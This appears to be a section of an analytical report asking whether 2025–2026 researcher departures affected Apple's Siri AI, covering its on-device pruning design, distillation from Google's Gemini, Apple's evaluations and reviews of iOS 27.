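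## Whether the departures affected the Siri that shipped

Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 14 September 2026, seven and a half months after Bloomberg reported the January exits. Reviewers mostly liked it. Siri AI's most unusual model grew out of a research paper by Apple staff, at least two of whom had left before the release, and Apple also used Google's models to train it. No public evidence shows that the five January departures delayed Siri or made it worse. The longer run of departures since 2025 may have made Apple more dependent on Google, but that is hard to test from outside the company.

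### What Apple presented in June 2026

Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June at its annual developers' conference. *WWDC26* (2026), Apple's press release for the event, calls it "an entirely new version of Siri". Craig Federighi, Amar Subramanya, Mike Rockwell and Sebastien Marineau then explained the design to journalists.

According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), a program called the System Orchestrator receives each request and chooses a model based on the request's complexity and how much personal information it needs. The program can also use actions inside apps, an index of the user's own content and whatever is on the screen. For current events, it uses a knowledge service that Apple has been building for several years. Stuart Bowers was responsible for how Siri decided to handle requests until he left, but nobody has reported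 how much of the orchestrator existed by then.

The orchestrator chooses among the third generation of Apple Foundation Models. In a research post, Apple describes five of them.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple discloses about it |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters, all in use at once |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active; new Siri voices and dictation |
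| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | The main server model, built for speed |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Makes and edits images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

Many iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence get only the smaller on-device model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, lists the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air as the phones that run the larger one, AFM Core Advanced. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes running a model of this size on phones with 12 GB of memory as the achievement.

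### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

A phone has a small amount of fast working memory and a much larger amount of slower flash memory, which holds photos and apps. A language model normally has to fit entirely in working memory because it uses its parameters to generate every token. At a common precision of two bytes per parameter, 20 billion parameters would fill 40 GB.

Compression helps a great deal. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, examined the Mac version from outside with standard system tools and found that the file with all 20 billion parameters takes up 4.95 GB, or about two bits per parameter. But 5 GB is still a lot to take from the other apps on a phone.

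The mixture-of-experts design of Apple's 2025 server model would not solve this problem by itself. Each token uses only a few parts of the network, called experts, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be close at hand, and flash memory is too slow to supply new ones token by token. Apple's solution was to choose the experts for a whole prompt. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that this avoids most of the swapping. It works as follows:

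1. The full model stays in flash memory. A core of parameters that every request needs stays in working memory.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small block reads it and picks the experts that suit it.
3. The device copies those experts into working memory and joins them to the shared core. The result is an ordinary model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
4. This smaller model writes the answer. Every so often the small block picks again, in case the text has moved on to something else.

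Simon measured a new choice about every 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen English words. Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use. Siri's new voices, for example, need only 1 billion.

On a MacBook Pro, Simon found that Core Advanced and its safety models held 2.0 GiB of memory two seconds after a long request, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. On 20 maths problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most energy-efficient open model tested, but it scored lowest of the four models. The test was small, but the low score fits the advice in Apple's developer guide against using the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

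### The authors of the pruning paper

Apple credits this design to instruction-following pruning, a technique its own researchers developed. Pruning means removing parts of a network to make it smaller. Ordinary pruning removes the same parts whatever the task, so a model that loses some of its coding ability loses it permanently. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes different parts for each prompt.

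Hou and colleagues used a small network of 302 million parameters to process the prompt and score the rows and columns in the main model's feed-forward layers, a standard part of language models. The main model then ran with only the highest-scoring rows and columns. They trained the two networks together, first on ordinary text and then on several million examples of instructions with answers. In the first stage, they cut each text into chunks and used one chunk to choose the parameters for predicting the next. This way, the main model could learn to group its skills into parts that the small network could select.

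The researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter model that used only 3 billion parameters for each prompt. It averaged 42.0 on coding tests, compared with 34.3 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 44.2 for the full 9-billion-parameter model, closing more than three quarters of the gap between them. On AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following test, it closed only about a third of the gap. The wait for the first token fell from 0.85 seconds with the full model to 0.47, but the researchers measured this on graphics processors, not on a phone.

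Seven of the paper's nine authors were on Apple's staff. The other two were Bairu Hou, an intern from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Shiyu Chang, who worked at that university. Ruoming Pang left Apple in July 2025, and Nan Du had left by September 2025. By the end of January 2026, the press had not reported that Qibin Chen, Jianyu Wang, Guoli Yin, Chong Wang or Tao Lei had left. None of the four researchers in Bloomberg's January article is an author of the paper.

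Apple kept using a piece of research after two of its seven staff authors (29%) had left, including the head of the whole team. Almost the same share of MM1's authors had left. Apple's continued use of the research counts against the idea that a company loses a team's work when the people who did it leave.

But this is an easy test to pass, because most of the staff authors seem to have stayed and the method was already written down. Apple also changed the method considerably. Hou and colleagues worked with models of at most 12 billion parameters and selected individual rows and columns once per prompt, whereas the finished model swaps blocks of experts in from flash memory and repeats the selection as it generates text. Apple hasn't named the people at the company who worked out these changes. An announcement also covers only the projects that survived, so if Apple dropped others because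 the people behind them had left, outsiders would never hear of them.

### How much of the models is Google's

In January, Apple and Google announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on" Gemini. In June, Apple said it had custom-built them "in collaboration with Google", which gave Google less credit. At the briefing, Subramanya said Apple had trained the two device models, the main server model and the image model on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Federighi added that Apple used none of the models that Google provides to its customers. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported that Apple did rely on Google models, but on different ones.

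Refining a model on Gemini's outputs is a form of distillation, which the Google agreement reportedly allowed. Suppose Gemini has written a one-sentence summary of an email. Apple's model is given the same prompt and, at each point in Gemini's sentence, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next in Gemini's sentence. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, while 0.9 gives about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the penalty, so over many examples its answers grow closer to Gemini's.

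This method does not copy any of Gemini's parameters into Apple's model. In a richer version, the smaller model is trained to match all of Gemini's probabilities, not just its chosen tokens, so it also learns which other words would have been nearly as good. Gemini could also score answers written by Apple's model. Apple has not disclosed which of these methods it used.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Subramanya as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but those words are MacRumors' summary of what he said. The summary is reasonable for the four models he was describing, but distillation was not new at Apple. Hou and colleagues had already trained one of their comparison models with a larger, 12-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The difference in 2026 was that Google supplied the teacher.

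Apple wrote in its post that all the models began from "a common initial foundation," but it is still unclear whether Apple trained that foundation from scratch. If Apple started from parameters that Google had already trained, Google's contribution would be much larger than "refined using outputs" suggests. Apple did the pretraining on TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents out, but it had used TPUs for earlier models too, so this is little evidence either way.

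Cloud Pro may be the custom Gemini model that Bloomberg reported in November 2025, since it is the most capable of the five models and runs in Google's cloud, but neither company has confirmed this. Subramanya described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models" and did not include it among the models refined on Gemini's outputs.

Simon found that Core Advanced splits text into tokens with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. Developers normally fix the vocabulary before pretraining, because the network needs a set of parameters for each entry. This match, which outsiders can measure, suggests that Google's technology influenced the model from an early stage. It fits less well with MacStories' guess that Apple was already developing the model and added Gemini's outputs later.

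The vocabulary doesn't prove that the models contain any of Google's parameters, though. Anyone can copy it from Gemma, and engineers can change a model's vocabulary later by retraining part of the network. Sharing a vocabulary also makes it easier to train one model to match another's probabilities. Most likely, Apple designed the device models and trained them partly on the output of Google's models, while Cloud Pro relies much more on Google's work.

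### Apple's evaluations

Apple tested the new models against its own 2025 models. In-house graders saw old and new models' answers to the same prompt and judged how well each answer followed the instructions, how truthful it was and how it presented the information. For prompts with images, they also judged whether the model had understood the picture. The last two columns below are calculated from Apple's figures, assuming the remaining prompts were ties.

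| Comparison with the older system | Preferred new | Preferred old | No preference | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main server model, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| Main server model, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Smaller device model, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| Smaller device model, images | – | – | – | Over 61% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

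For the smaller device model's image results, Apple reported only the share with ties excluded, so that figure looks better than it should next to the 45.6% for text. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by about a further 10% over the main server model.

These gains are large, particularly on the server, but they are measured only against Apple's own models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the company's 2025 report, also compared its models with open ones from other developers, but the 2026 post does not. The post also omits the number of prompts and graders, and whether the graders knew which model had written which answer. Apple was still changing the models in June, so the figures don't describe exactly what people received in September. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks for later in the summer.

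The tests also can't separate Apple's contribution from Google's. Separating them would require a comparison with a version of the same model trained without Gemini's outputs. Apple may well have made one during development, but it hasn't published any results from it.

### Release and reviews

Apple released iOS 27 with Siri AI on September 14, as Pandey's *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice* (2026) confirmed that day. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) had reported the date from Apple's autumn event. Siri AI did not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union, though it was available there on Macs and the Vision Pro. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires large technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. Apple said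 regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. In July, the test version had worked only in English and in the United States, and regulation had put a launch in China in doubt. The limits in Europe and China come from regulation, so they don't show whether Apple was short of researchers.

Reviews of the finished software were favourable. In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) called the system "a marked improvement over its predecessor" and described Siri AI as its one major new feature. In *iOS 27 Review*, published three days before the release, Adorno (2026) found the system "refreshingly polished".

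*iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) is more useful here because Viticci judges the models and the product separately. Viticci thought the models "subpar compared to the competition" and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. Apple's models scored far behind those of the leading American laboratories on a benchmark Viticci linked to on Reddit. Yet Viticci called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the phone, can use information about the phone's owner and can act inside apps.

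Those advantages come mostly from the software around the models, so the praise is little evidence of how well the AFM team coped with losing people. The criticism is directly about the team's area, but it shouldn't be blamed on the departures, because Apple's testers had reportedly preferred Claude to anything Apple had built in the first half of 2025, before most of the named researchers left.

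Earlier reviews of the test versions found more specific faults. Gizmodo's *Apple F*cking Did It* (2026) describes a month of using Siri AI, which delighted the reviewer overall. Siri found the reviewer's flight details and chained several tasks together, but when asked to rotate a photo, it opened the cropping tool and explained how to do it by hand. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reported that Siri found delivery messages only in Apple's own Mail app, not in Gmail. Choosing the right action was close to Bowers's old job, so his departure might have affected how well Siri did this. But these were July test versions, and Siri had made such mistakes for years while he was there.

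### What the departures changed

The departures may have made no difference to the Siri of September 2026. Some of the work was probably finished before the January group left, since Apple had five models ready to demonstrate by early June. The areas they had specialised in did not obviously suffer either. Haoxuan You and Yinfei Yang had worked on understanding images, and the new server model beat its predecessor on images by about four to one. Zirui Wang had led post-training, which Apple says it expanded for the new models.

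Google's help makes it hard to tell whether the departures affected Siri. Gemini can supply the example answers and ratings that post-training depends on, so Apple may have lost people who were good at this work and used Gemini to make up for the loss. Siri would then seem unharmed, but Apple would depend more on Google.

If the exits had made Siri miss its internal March target, the delays should have started after people resigned and been worst in the parts of Siri they were responsible for. Test versions were already very slow in late 2025, which suggests that the January group's exits did not cause the delay. Apple's internal schedules could settle the question by showing whether groups that lost people fell further behind than the others. Former managers might also describe those schedules, perhaps in evidence for a lawsuit, but nobody has so far.

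Research on other workplaces suggests that losing a colleague reduces people's output, but too gradually to see in a single product. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with collaborators of similar scientists who lived. After the deaths, the collaborators' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) applied a similar method to American tax and patent records. Eight years after an inventor's early death, former co-inventors earned about 4% less and had about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Studying deaths helps isolate the effect of losing a colleague, because resignations often result from a project going badly and deaths rarely do. But a colleague who has moved to Google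 can still answer some questions, a company can hire a replacement, and neither study measured whether a team finished a product on time. An effect of this size at Apple would be too small to detect in reviews of iOS 27.

The most plausible lasting effect of the departures is deeper dependence on Google, but their timing limits how much of it they could have caused. Apple began reviewing outside models in the spring of 2025, before Tom Gunter and Pang left, so their exits can't have started the search. They could have influenced its outcome, because Apple had lost the head of its model team and the person who had led pretraining by the time it settled on Google. The January group left too late to affect that choice, so losing them could only make Google harder to replace.

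The results of Apple's internal comparison of its own models with outside ones would help show whether the departures affected its choice between them. The departures probably had little to do with the choice if Apple's models trailed by the same distance throughout 2025, but they would look much more important if the models were catching up until the summer and then stalled. A contributor list for the 2026 models would also help, because comparing it with the 2025 list would show how many people had stayed.

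The next generation of models will be a better test of the departures' effect than Siri AI was. If Apple replaces Cloud Pro with a model it trained itself, it will have either rebuilt what it lost or lost less than the headlines suggested. Continued reliance on Gemini would be harder to interpret, because Apple might prefer to buy a model even if it could build one.
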